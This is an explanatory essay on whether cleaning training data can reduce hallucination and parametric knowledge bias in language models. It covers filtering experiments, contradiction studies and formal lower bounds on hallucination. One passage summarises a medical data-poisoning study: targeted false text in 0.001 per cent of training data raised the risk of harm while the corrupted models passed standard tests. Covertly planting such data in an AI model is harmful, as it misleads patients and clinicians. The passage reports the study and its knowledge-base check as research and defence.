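# Can cleaner training data cure hallucination and parametric knowledge bias in language models?

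## What are hallucination and parametric knowledge bias, and what does it mean to clean training data?

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and some of their fluent answers are false. Researchers call it hallucination when a model produces a plausible statement that is false or not supported by the text it was given. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

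Parametric knowledge bias occurs when a user pastes a document into the prompt and asks a question about it, but the model answers from what it learned in training instead. To the user, this looks much like hallucination. Both faults come at least partly from the training text, so an obvious remedy is to clean that text by removing bad pages, correcting errors, and changing how often good pages appear. How much cleaning can help depends on how training uses the text.

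### How a model learns, and where the facts go

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers collect a huge corpus, most of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model predicts the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Nobody marks sentences as true or false, so the model learns to predict a myth repeated on a thousand pages just as it learns to predict a fact repeated equally often.

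This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe such models as completion machines. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the ones that receive a high reward more likely. In one common version, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

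Few companies publish their whole training process, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI built its Olmo 3 models, from raw text to finished assistant. The team started with 9 trillion tokens of already cleaned text and drew about 6 trillion from it for pretraining. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering text, then on long documents, and finally went through post-training. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, and everything before post-training took 47 of those days. At two dollars per processor-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million. Testing a cleaner corpus at that scale would mean paying for those 47 days again, which is a good reason to run such tests on small models.

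Researchers have a fair idea of where language models store facts. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, transform the information at each position. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises how these layers work together to complete a sentence about a person's birthplace. An early attention layer combines the parts of the name into a single representation. The feed-forward layers use that representation like a database key and add what the model has stored about the person, such as birthplace, employer and university. A late attention layer then selects the item the sentence needs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*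 (2025) explains that the links between a name and its associated facts are stored in fixed weights, so a familiar name brings up several facts at once. The evidence for this account comes largely from experiments that probed or edited the feed-forward layers, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls that evidence strong.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall without looking anything up ("parameters" is another word for weights). Zucchet and colleagues distinguish this from memorisation, which is remembering an exact sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France". A model with knowledge can use the fact in sentences it has never seen. They also describe training as lossy compression, because the weights cannot keep everything in the corpus. What the weights keep depends on the model's design, the training objective and the make-up of the text.

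### Two kinds of hallucination

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning, and the change still causes trouble. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output with no connection to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarisation adopted it next. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. In one example, an article reports that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary gives the year as 2021. This counts as a hallucination because the summary disagrees with the article. Once chatbots began to answer questions without a source text, people also applied the word to output that disagreed with the facts.

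Huang and colleagues therefore divide hallucinations into two types. A factual error contradicts real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness error contradicts the text in the prompt or goes beyond it. For example, a passage says the Nile begins in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary says it begins in a mountain range.

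An answer can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. If a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, its answer is true but contradicts the prompt. Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on what Liu and colleagues call a conflict policy, a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. A claim that a method cuts hallucination by 40 per cent therefore means little unless we know which policy was used to count hallucinations.

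Some researchers judge answers against a third standard, the training data itself. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, does this for one class of answers. By this standard, a model that repeats a myth from its training data has not hallucinated, so removing the myth would not reduce hallucination. Cleaning can count as a treatment for hallucination only if answers are judged against real-world facts or the text in the prompt.

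### Memory against the page

A model's context is the text it receives when it is used, including the question and any accompanying documents. Ji and colleagues use the term parametric knowledge bias for cases where the context and the model's parametric knowledge disagree and models "prioritize parametric knowledge over the provided input". They class it, like poor decoding, as a fault of training and inference rather than of data. This makes sense because the stored knowledge is useful in most tasks, and the fault lies in the choice between two sources. The remembered fact can also be true. For example, a model that has learned the usual notice period for a tenancy can wrongly give that figure when the lease in its context specifies an unusual one.

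Other authors use "parametric knowledge bias" more loosely. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, start from the definition by Ji and colleagues but extend it to questions worded too differently from the form in which the model stored the answer. These are failures of recall, since the prompt contains no competing text for memory to override. A survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, correctly describes the preference for memory but in the next sentence applies the name to memorisation itself. The narrow sense is worth keeping because the two problems need different treatment. A model that cannot recall a fact may need to see it more often in training, whereas one that ignores a document in its prompt may already have learned the relevant facts too strongly.

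### What developers do when they clean

Data-centric methods change only the training text, using five basic operations. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey, records several of the examples.

- Filtering drops documents that look unreliable. OpenAI cleaned the web text for GPT-3 by comparing it with a range of high-quality reference collections.
- Deduplication removes extra copies. The Olmo team wrote new software to do this across trillions of tokens.
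- Correction repairs a text and keeps it. For a dataset that pairs tables with sentences, annotators cut from each sentence the phrases that the table did not support.
- Reweighting changes how often the model meets a source. Meta made Wikipedia and similar sources a larger share of the training text for Llama 2.
- Rewriting puts the same content in another form. One group added the document's title to the front of every sentence, so that each sentence could stand alone as a fact.

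Model-based methods leave the corpus unchanged. Developers can change the training objective, for instance by rewarding responses such as "I don't know", or edit the weights that store a particular fact. They can also change decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words. Context-aware decoding, for example, compares the probabilities with and without a supplied document and favours the words that the document makes more likely. Retrieval leaves the model itself unchanged, and instead fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

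"Clean" had a stricter meaning a few years ago. Ji and colleagues wrote mainly about datasets of pairs, such as a table and its description or an article and its summary, where an annotator can check one against the other. In WikiBio, which pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with the opening sentences of their articles, 62 per cent of the sentences contain information that the box lacks. A model trained on such pairs learns to add information that isn't in its source. Zhang and colleagues report that rewriting pairs of this kind by hand reduced hallucination. A pretraining corpus has no paired source to check against, and at trillions of tokens it is too large for anyone to read. Zhang and colleagues find that developers mostly use simple rules of thumb to select text. The results from rewriting pairs by hand are therefore weak evidence of what filtering can do for a modern corpus.

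Yang and colleagues divide the remedies for hallucination into data-centric and model-based in just this way, but their account of its causes gives little support to the data filtering they recommend. They name three causes: memorisation, which they call the primary cause, citing a 2023 study by McKenna and colleagues; datasets that pair an input with a reference text that disagrees with it on the facts; and the fixed date at which a model's knowledge stops. They recommend careful filtering, with GPT-3 and the extra weight on Wikipedia as examples, but cite no measurement of hallucination before and after. Cleaning can fix mismatched pairs, but the pretraining text in those examples does not come in pairs. Removing false sentences would not stop memorisation, because a model memorises true sentences as readily as false ones, and no filter can supply text written after training ended. Deduplication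 is more likely to reduce memorisation, since repeated passages are known to make models more likely to recite them. The survey cites the McKenna study again under model-based methods, as evidence that models rely on memory over the prompt. It therefore lists the same cause under both headings, and neither use supports the recommendation to filter.

### Five sources of a wrong answer

It helps to ask what exactly went wrong before choosing a remedy. Take an invented bridge, the Tellin Bridge, which opened in 1931.

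1. The model learned a falsehood. A travel site printed 1913 by mistake, dozens of pages copied it, and the model answers 1913.
2. The fact is absent from the data. No page in the corpus names the engineer. The model supplies a name that sounds right.
3. The fact is present, but the model learned it weakly. A single council report says which foundry made the steel. The model can finish that sentence when it sees the report's opening lines, and names the wrong foundry when someone simply asks.
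4. The fact has gone out of date. Every page gives the toll as two crowns, and the council abolished the toll a month after the training text ends.
5. Memory overrides the context. A user pastes in the council's notice that crossing is now free and asks what it costs to cross. The model says two crowns.

Huang and colleagues describe real counterparts of the first four. They add that facts can be absent because developers may have no right to train on the copyrighted books and papers that contain them.

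A model that never learned a fact and one that learned it weakly are hard to tell apart, because both give a wrong answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models in two ways on each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In the first test, the model saw the original passage up to the point where the answer should come, and had to continue it or answer a question about it. If it succeeded in more than half of the tries, the fact counted as stored in its weights. In the second, the model had to answer four ordinary questions, two of which ran in the reverse direction (who played their first concert at this club, instead of where did this band first play). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they didn't write out their reasoning before answering.

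Two features of the test widen the gap between those numbers. A model had to answer all four questions correctly to count as knowing a fact, so one awkwardly phrased question could make it fail. Wikipedia is also the source that developers are most likely to include and repeat in training data, so models probably store a smaller share of facts from outside it. Even allowing for both, much of the knowledge that large models seem to lack is stored in them but can't be recalled.

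### Answering and abstaining

The first four sources lead to a hallucination only if the model answers instead of abstaining (declining to answer). If a model lacks the name of the Tellin Bridge's engineer and says "I don't know", it has a gap in its knowledge but has stated nothing false. Data can fill that gap, but whether the model guesses depends largely on post-training and on how developers score answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing never lowers the score. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a different scheme, from the researcher John Schulman, which gives 1 point for a confident right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus 4 for a confident wrong answer. Under this scheme, a confident answer scores better on average than abstaining only when its chance of being right is above 80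 per cent.

A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, but it is useless. Abstaining only on wrong answers requires distinguishing them from right ones, which current models do only roughly. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a model that is wrong a quarter of the time and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong about as well as published methods do. To reduce its errors to 5 per cent, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and having models express uncertainty instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. The learned falsehood is the hardest of the four to catch this way, because a model trained on dozens of pages containing "1913" may have no uncertainty to express.

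Training a model to abstain also requires data that fit that particular model. Wee and Baghdadi fine-tuned a small model, LLaMA 7B, to say "I don't know" to questions that had been answered wrongly in an earlier test. When the test results were LLaMA 7B's own, it learned to abstain in roughly the right places. When they came from a larger model that knew more, the training examples contained more correct answers, but LLaMA 7B gave on average 125 per cent more wrong answers to new questions. It also gave about 11 per cent more right answers, and the experiment covers only one pair of models and one set of trivia questions.

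The fifth source does not fit this pattern. The notice in the prompt contains the right answer to the question about the toll, so the model has no reason to abstain. It has to base its answer on the notice.

The question of whether cleaner training data can cure these faults therefore has two parts. The first is whether cleaning reduces the number of false statements a model makes, and the second is whether it makes the model rely less on memory when the context contradicts it. The answers could differ, since a model trained only on true sentences about the Tellin Bridge could still quote the old toll to a user whose prompt includes the notice abolishing it.

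## How much hallucination comes from false statements in the training data, and do filters remove them?

Language models repeat popular misconceptions, which is the best reason to think that cleaner data would help. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A question of this kind might ask whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a model trained on web text will tend to give the popular answer. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) point out in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* that larger models were generally less truthful on this test than smaller ones. The larger models had learned the content of the web more thoroughly, including its misconceptions.

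Some later gains on TruthfulQA came without any change to the pretraining text. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) report that post-training raised the truthfulness score of Meta's Llama 2 from 50.18 to 64.14 per cent. They also list a method that adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, which added 32.6 points in one case. A model that switches to the true answer after such an adjustment had probably learned both that answer and the myth in pretraining.

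Lee and colleagues tested particular facts about people, places and events rather than misconceptions. They had five models, with 126 million to 530 billion weights, continue about 16,000 opening sentences, and counted as errors any names that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The error rate fell from 63.69 per cent in the smallest model to 33.30 per cent in the largest. All five models had trained on the same corpus, so its false statements cannot explain the 30-point gap. The largest model's error rate fell again, to 20.85 per cent, when it always chose the most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random, but its text became far more repetitive. The measure inflates error rates because it counts a true name as an error whenever the Wikipedia article omits it, though this matters less for comparisons between models.

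### Planted and contradictory statements

Researchers can test the effect of false statements directly by planting some in the training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues did this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They simulated an attack by putting false medical information into a popular training dataset, according to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They corrupted as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data, or one token in every 100,000. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where some of the team work, reports that this significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 60 million tokens, roughly the length of several hundred books. The attack targeted selected medical topics, so false text could make up a large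 part of the training data on any one of them.

The damage was hard to see because the corrupted models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. As a remedy, the team checked the models' answers against a database of established medical knowledge, without changing the corpus. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, an article on the technology site Hackster, reports that this check could catch about 90% of harmful content. The study shows that a small amount of targeted misinformation can cause errors. We can't use it to estimate how many everyday errors have this cause, because most mistakes on the web weren't planted and true pages usually contradict them.

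Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied how models handle such contradictions in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They created short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that differed only in the university or employer. They continued the pretraining of four models, with 1 to 4 billion weights, on all the biographies, then had each model complete sentences about where a person studied or worked. All four models gave the second version for about half of the people with two biographies.

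For comparison, Pham and colleagues trained copies of the models without the second biographies. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty about the next word fell together in both copies through the middle layers. From layer 40 onwards, it fell almost to zero in the copy trained on clean data but rose again in the other. The model trained on both biographies seems to store both versions and to select one only in its last layers. Amplifying the attention components that favoured the first version switched the answer in 84 to 99 per cent of cases, but in only 48 to 78 per cent when the data concerned real people and events.

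In this experiment, removing the second biographies eliminated the models' uncertainty. The researchers knew which biographies to delete because they had written the contradictions themselves. The wording alone doesn't show which of two otherwise identical biographies is false. Pham and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that models favour formal, well-written text with fewer spelling mistakes, which would give a well-written false statement an advantage over a badly written true one. They caution that conflicts added by further training may differ from those that models pick up during ordinary pretraining.

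### The evidence that surveys cite for filtering

Lamba and colleagues say that careful curation of the training corpus brings "a significant decrease" in hallucination, but their evidence is much weaker. They cite Lee and colleagues for the claim that a filtered, textbook-style dataset is likely to improve factual consistency. Yet Lee and colleagues found that continuing to train a model on factual text, such as Wikipedia, does not guarantee better accuracy. They reduced the largest model's error rate from 33.3 to 14.5 per cent only after also changing the form of the text, the training objective and the method of sampling words.

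For dataset curation, Lamba and colleagues cite a deduplication study in which a measure of memorisation fell tenfold, from 1.926 to 0.189 per cent. But a model could recite less of its training text and still state just as many falsehoods. They also say that removing repetitive sentences and noisy translations reduces hallucination in machine translation. The paper they cite for this, on a model called mmT5, instead added language-specific modules to stop the model from answering in the wrong language.

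The survey includes one before-and-after measurement of factual accuracy, from a 2025 study by Si and colleagues. After they filtered the fine-tuning examples, the model's score rose by 8.6 points on FActScore, which breaks a long answer into single claims and counts how many a trusted source supports. Scores also rose by 5.1 points on a second test of long answers and by 7.2 on a test of faithfulness to supplied text. This is evidence that data selection can reduce hallucination, but only in post-training, where the examples are few enough for developers to score each one.

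*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), an older survey, makes the more modest claim that quality filtering usually improves "model performance", a term that covers many kinds of test. It also reports a 2021 finding by Leo Gao that aggressive filtering can make models worse at a wide range of tasks, because the filter's measure is a poor proxy for quality.

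### What filters measure

Most filters measure the form of a page or its resemblance to other pages. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods developed. Early datasets such as C4 used fixed rules, for example to identify a page's language or to drop lines without closing punctuation. Later ones also used lists of unwanted web addresses and filters for toxic language and personal information. More recently, developers have prompted a language model to judge, for example, whether a page's content is educational.

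*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much text five common filters keep from a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
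| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass the three filters above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages from RefinedWeb that also survive deduplication and score well with a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The quality classifier in the last row learns from examples of good text and ordinary web text, so a high score means that a page resembles the good examples. The travel site from the last section says that the Tellin Bridge opened in 1913. That page could easily pass all five filters because it is in English, avoids repetition, uses common words and reads well. The council's record gives the correct year, 1931, but that record could fail several of the filters if it survives only as a badly scanned table.

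A language model that grades pages could in principle check facts too, but running a large one on billions of documents is too expensive, so developers usually train a smaller model to predict its grades. Busa-Fekete and colleagues instead group similar documents into clusters and have a language model grade a sample from each. If the grades mostly agree, they keep or discard the whole cluster. Otherwise, they split it and repeat the process. They used this method to select 172 billion tokens for Gemma 3 models of up to 4 billion weights, which then did better on eight standard benchmarks than models trained on a random selection. None of the eight measures false statements in text that a model writes freely. The method is also poorly suited to finding false statements, because two pages with conflicting claims about a vaccine share most of their vocabulary and are therefore likely to land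 in the same cluster and be kept or discarded together.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues then tested whether developers need to filter at all. Their title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that methods built on human expertise eventually lose to simpler ones that make better use of growing computing power. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion weights with and without filters. For each dataset they varied model size and training length, often repeating the same text many times, and compared the best results.

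They scored the models mainly by loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next in a text. The test text came from the English part of C4, educational web pages, and textbook-like documents written by a language model. These are closer to filtered text than to raw web pages, so the comparison did not favour the unfiltered sample.

On the 670-million-token sample, the smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions. Models with 330 million weights or more, however, did better with unfiltered text than with all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with 1 billion weights trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, so Mohri and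 colleagues increased that filter's version to 100 million tokens, but it still did worse than the unfiltered text.

Even adding deliberate junk did little lasting harm to larger models. The researchers added web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original sample. Models with 330 million weights eventually did better when trained on any but the most diluted mixture than on the original sample alone. Scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can still learn that the two are connected.

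A simplified mathematical model helps to explain this. It assumes that a corpus mixes several tasks, such as predicting news articles and predicting spam, and that the inputs for different tasks are fully distinguishable. A language model with enough capacity can then learn a separate pattern for each task, so the spam does not interfere with the news. A smaller one has to give up the weakest patterns, and its error grows by the sum of their squared strengths. Scrambled text is distinguishable from ordinary text after a few words, but not at the start of a document, and there the model trained with scrambled text lost its advantage. A false sentence in ordinary prose may never be distinguishable from a true one, so the mathematics gives no reason to expect a larger model to keep the two apart.

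The crossover comes later with more text. A model with 1 billion weights needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to beat RefinedWeb, about three passes with 2 billion tokens and about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to all 240 trillion tokens in two ways, and both times found a crossover near 10^30 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. Because the projection covers a 24,000-fold increase in text, the exact figure could be far off. For now, filtering remains useful because computing power is limited.

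Filtering may reduce hallucination indirectly. Mohri and colleagues cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on artificial data, in which junk text greatly reduced how much knowledge a model could store. A filter that removes spam could therefore leave more room for facts, even if it removes no false statements.

### How much convincing falsehood is there?

The case for unfiltered text depends on how many convincing falsehoods the web contains. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough pages contained that error. To estimate how common such pages are, they took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and searched Common Crawl for pages with matching keywords. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

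Astronomy questions had an average of 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 refuting ones. The averages were 2.67 and 0.17 for college biology, 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and zero for world religions. Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least ten to one in every subject, although most pages were neither.

The audit is small, and the web is probably at its most accurate on exam questions. Few people have a motive to spread falsehoods about astronomy, whereas TruthfulQA focuses on questions that many people get wrong. An average can also hide individual questions on which most pages are mistaken. The pages date from before 2023, so they include little AI-written text. Newer collections will contain more, including fluent hallucinations that could pass a quality filter. Mohri and colleagues say it is unclear whether this will do harm.

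They also work out when a filter would make a correct answer more likely. Suppose that a well-trained model weighs the training examples most similar to a question and gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Let *p* be the correct answer's share before filtering. Let *r* be the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of correct examples that it keeps. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability then rises by

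−log(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*).

The filter helps only if *r* is below 1, which means it removes a larger share of the wrong pages than of the correct ones. It does nothing if *r* equals 1 and does harm if *r* is above 1, even if it removes most of the corpus. For example, 100 equally relevant pages about the Tellin Bridge might include 40 that give the correct year and 60 that repeat the mistake. A filter that drops half of each group leaves the probability of the correct answer at 40 per cent. If the filter selects for polished travel writing and keeps 36 of the wrong pages but only 12 of the correct ones, the probability falls to 25 per cent.

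For the astronomy questions, about 94 per cent of the pages that take a side are correct, so even a perfect truth filter could add only about six percentage points. Such a filter could help much more where a misconception dominates the web, but ordinary filters aren't especially likely to remove the misconception. A strict filter can also delete the only page that contains a correct fact, leaving the model without an answer it might otherwise have had.

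Removing every myth from the training data might have a downside. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that filtering toxic text makes models less likely to produce it but also worse at recognising it. The same could happen with misinformation, since a model that has never seen a popular myth may be less able to correct a user who believes it. Developers would not need to keep thousands of copies of a myth to prevent this, and pages that state the myth and explain why it is wrong might work better.

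### Loss and factual accuracy

Mohri and colleagues measured loss and performance on three multiple-choice benchmarks, two on everyday physical and social reasoning and one on easy science questions. They did not measure hallucination, and loss is an unreliable substitute. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced FACTOR, a test of whether a model gives a true continuation of a passage more probability than false variants. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, and OPT, with 66 billion, had similar perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, but significantly different accuracy on this test.

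The difference arises because loss averages over every word. A model can lower its average loss by getting better at grammar, style and common phrases while still getting the year a bridge opened wrong. Training on unfiltered text could therefore lower the loss while either increasing or reducing factual errors. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on the full web probably learn some inaccuracies, which they expect to be rare.

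A direct test would need little computing time. All their experiments together took just over 20,000 processor-hours, about 1.5 per cent of the time needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model. Researchers could repeat the comparison and score each pair of models on FACTOR or on questions about common misconceptions. The questions would have to cover widely repeated facts, because models this small, trained on so little text, learn few others.

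## Would a model trained only on true statements still hallucinate?

Suppose a developer could remove every false statement from the training corpus and keep every true one. A base model trained on that corpus could not pick up myths from it, but it would still state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for a broad class of models and derived a minimum rate for these falsehoods.

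The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can work out whether this is true without having seen the original post. Arithmetic does follow a pattern, so a model that has learned the rule can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison.

A base model has to predict text it has not seen, including new posts about people's lunches. It therefore has to give some probability to lunches that its training text never mentions. Few of these possible lunches really happened, and the model can't tell which ones did, so when it writes about an unmentioned lunch, the sentence is almost always false.

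The minimum hallucination rate depends on how much the corpus leaves out. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the probability that the next example from the same source contains a fact that the corpus lacks. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate, called the singleton rate, is the number of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, divided by the total number of examples. If an example is removed from the corpus at random, its fact will be missing from the rest only if that example was a singleton, so the singleton rate is roughly the chance that a fresh example contains something new.

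Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate close to or above the singleton rate. When a calibrated weather forecaster predicts a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 30 per cent of those days. Similarly, under Kalai and Vempala's definition, all the facts to which a calibrated model gives a certain probability should together turn up in real text as often as the model generates them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that this test can be easy to pass, since even a model that gives every statement the same probability is calibrated if all statements go into a single group.

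If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. But CVs, indexes and reference lists repeat the titles of books and articles, so Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for models to invent references. Invented references were nonetheless among the most notorious hallucinations at the time.

### From judging statements to writing them

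Kalai and colleagues later derived this result from a more general one, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They start from a task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels statements as valid or not. Half of the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are errors chosen at random from all plausible errors. The classifier can easily spot misspelled greetings, but wrong birthdays look just like correct ones.

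Any base model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |E| be the number of plausible errors. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that the model's performance as a classifier limits its performance as a writer:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
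- err_iiv is the share of statements that the same model mislabels in the Is-It-Valid task.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between two probabilities for the group of statements above the threshold: the probability that the model gives the group, and the group's actual share of the training distribution.

The proof has a separate case for each of the two mistakes a classifier can make. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model generates each accepted error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much.

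The second mistake is to reject a true statement. Suppose rejected true statements make up 10 per cent of real text. A calibrated model then gives about 10 per cent of its output to statements below the threshold. Each valid statement in this group has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so with 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, valid statements make up at most 0.3 per cent of the output. The rest of the group, at least about 9.7 per cent of the output, consists of errors.

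The argument is strong only if δ is small, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model gives 70 per cent of its probability to the statements above the threshold, but they make up 80 per cent of real text. It could lower its loss without learning any new facts by scaling up all those probabilities by the same factor and scaling down the rest. δ equals the slope of the loss as that factor changes, so as long as δ is well above zero, training can still reduce the loss this way, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

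OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On a multiple-choice exam, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. This is only indirect evidence, since choosing between four options is a much narrower task than writing freely.

### The birthday calculation

Kalai and colleagues then apply the general bound to arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text contains either the right answer or "I don't know". Let N be the number of training examples and sr the singleton rate, which here counts only questions that the text answers exactly once. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

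err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and ln is the natural logarithm. The third term accounts for random variation in which examples the corpus contains.

Suppose 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a corpus are singletons, so sr = 0.2. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, which makes the second term 2/364, or about 0.005. The rest depends on the size of the corpus.

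| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | About 0.08 − δ |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | About 0.19 − δ |

With these figures, the formula gives no guarantee until N reaches about 330,000, and at a billion the bound almost equals the singleton rate. The bound is therefore most informative for large corpora and for questions with many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so the second term is 2 and the bound is useless.

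Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Their example is an algorithm that memorises every date it sees. For people it has not seen, it outputs "I don't know" at the same rate as the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20.

This ideal algorithm makes errors only on people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus. It gets the singletons right, and their number matters only as an estimate of how much is missing. Real models can do worse because they also fail to reproduce many facts in their training data.

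The rates are also shares of statements, not of people. If the training text contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 200 are singletons and the other 800 concern 50 celebrities, the singleton rate is 20 per cent, but 200 of the 250 people, or 80 per cent, appear only once. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The error rate should be far above the theorem's minimum for users who ask mainly about obscure people, and close to zero for those who ask about Einstein.

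### Which models escape the bound?

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never makes an error, but it is badly calibrated because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. Post-training can also make a model abstain more often, although most benchmarks still reward guessing.

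Poor calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) identified the simplest property that makes hallucination unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's setting. They call it innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. When all the training data are true, only a model that innovates can hallucinate. Das and Srivastava proved that a model that innovates will also, with high probability, hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakened as the corpus grew, so it seemed that enough data might solve the problem. The new proof rules this out for any model that continues to innovate.

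This result depends heavily on an assumption, shared with the original, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the corpus. The assumption excludes cases like addition, where a model that has learned to add can write thousands of correct sums it has never seen, and so innovates without hallucinating. It suits facts like birthdays or what someone ate for lunch much better than science or mathematics, where one fact often helps to predict another.

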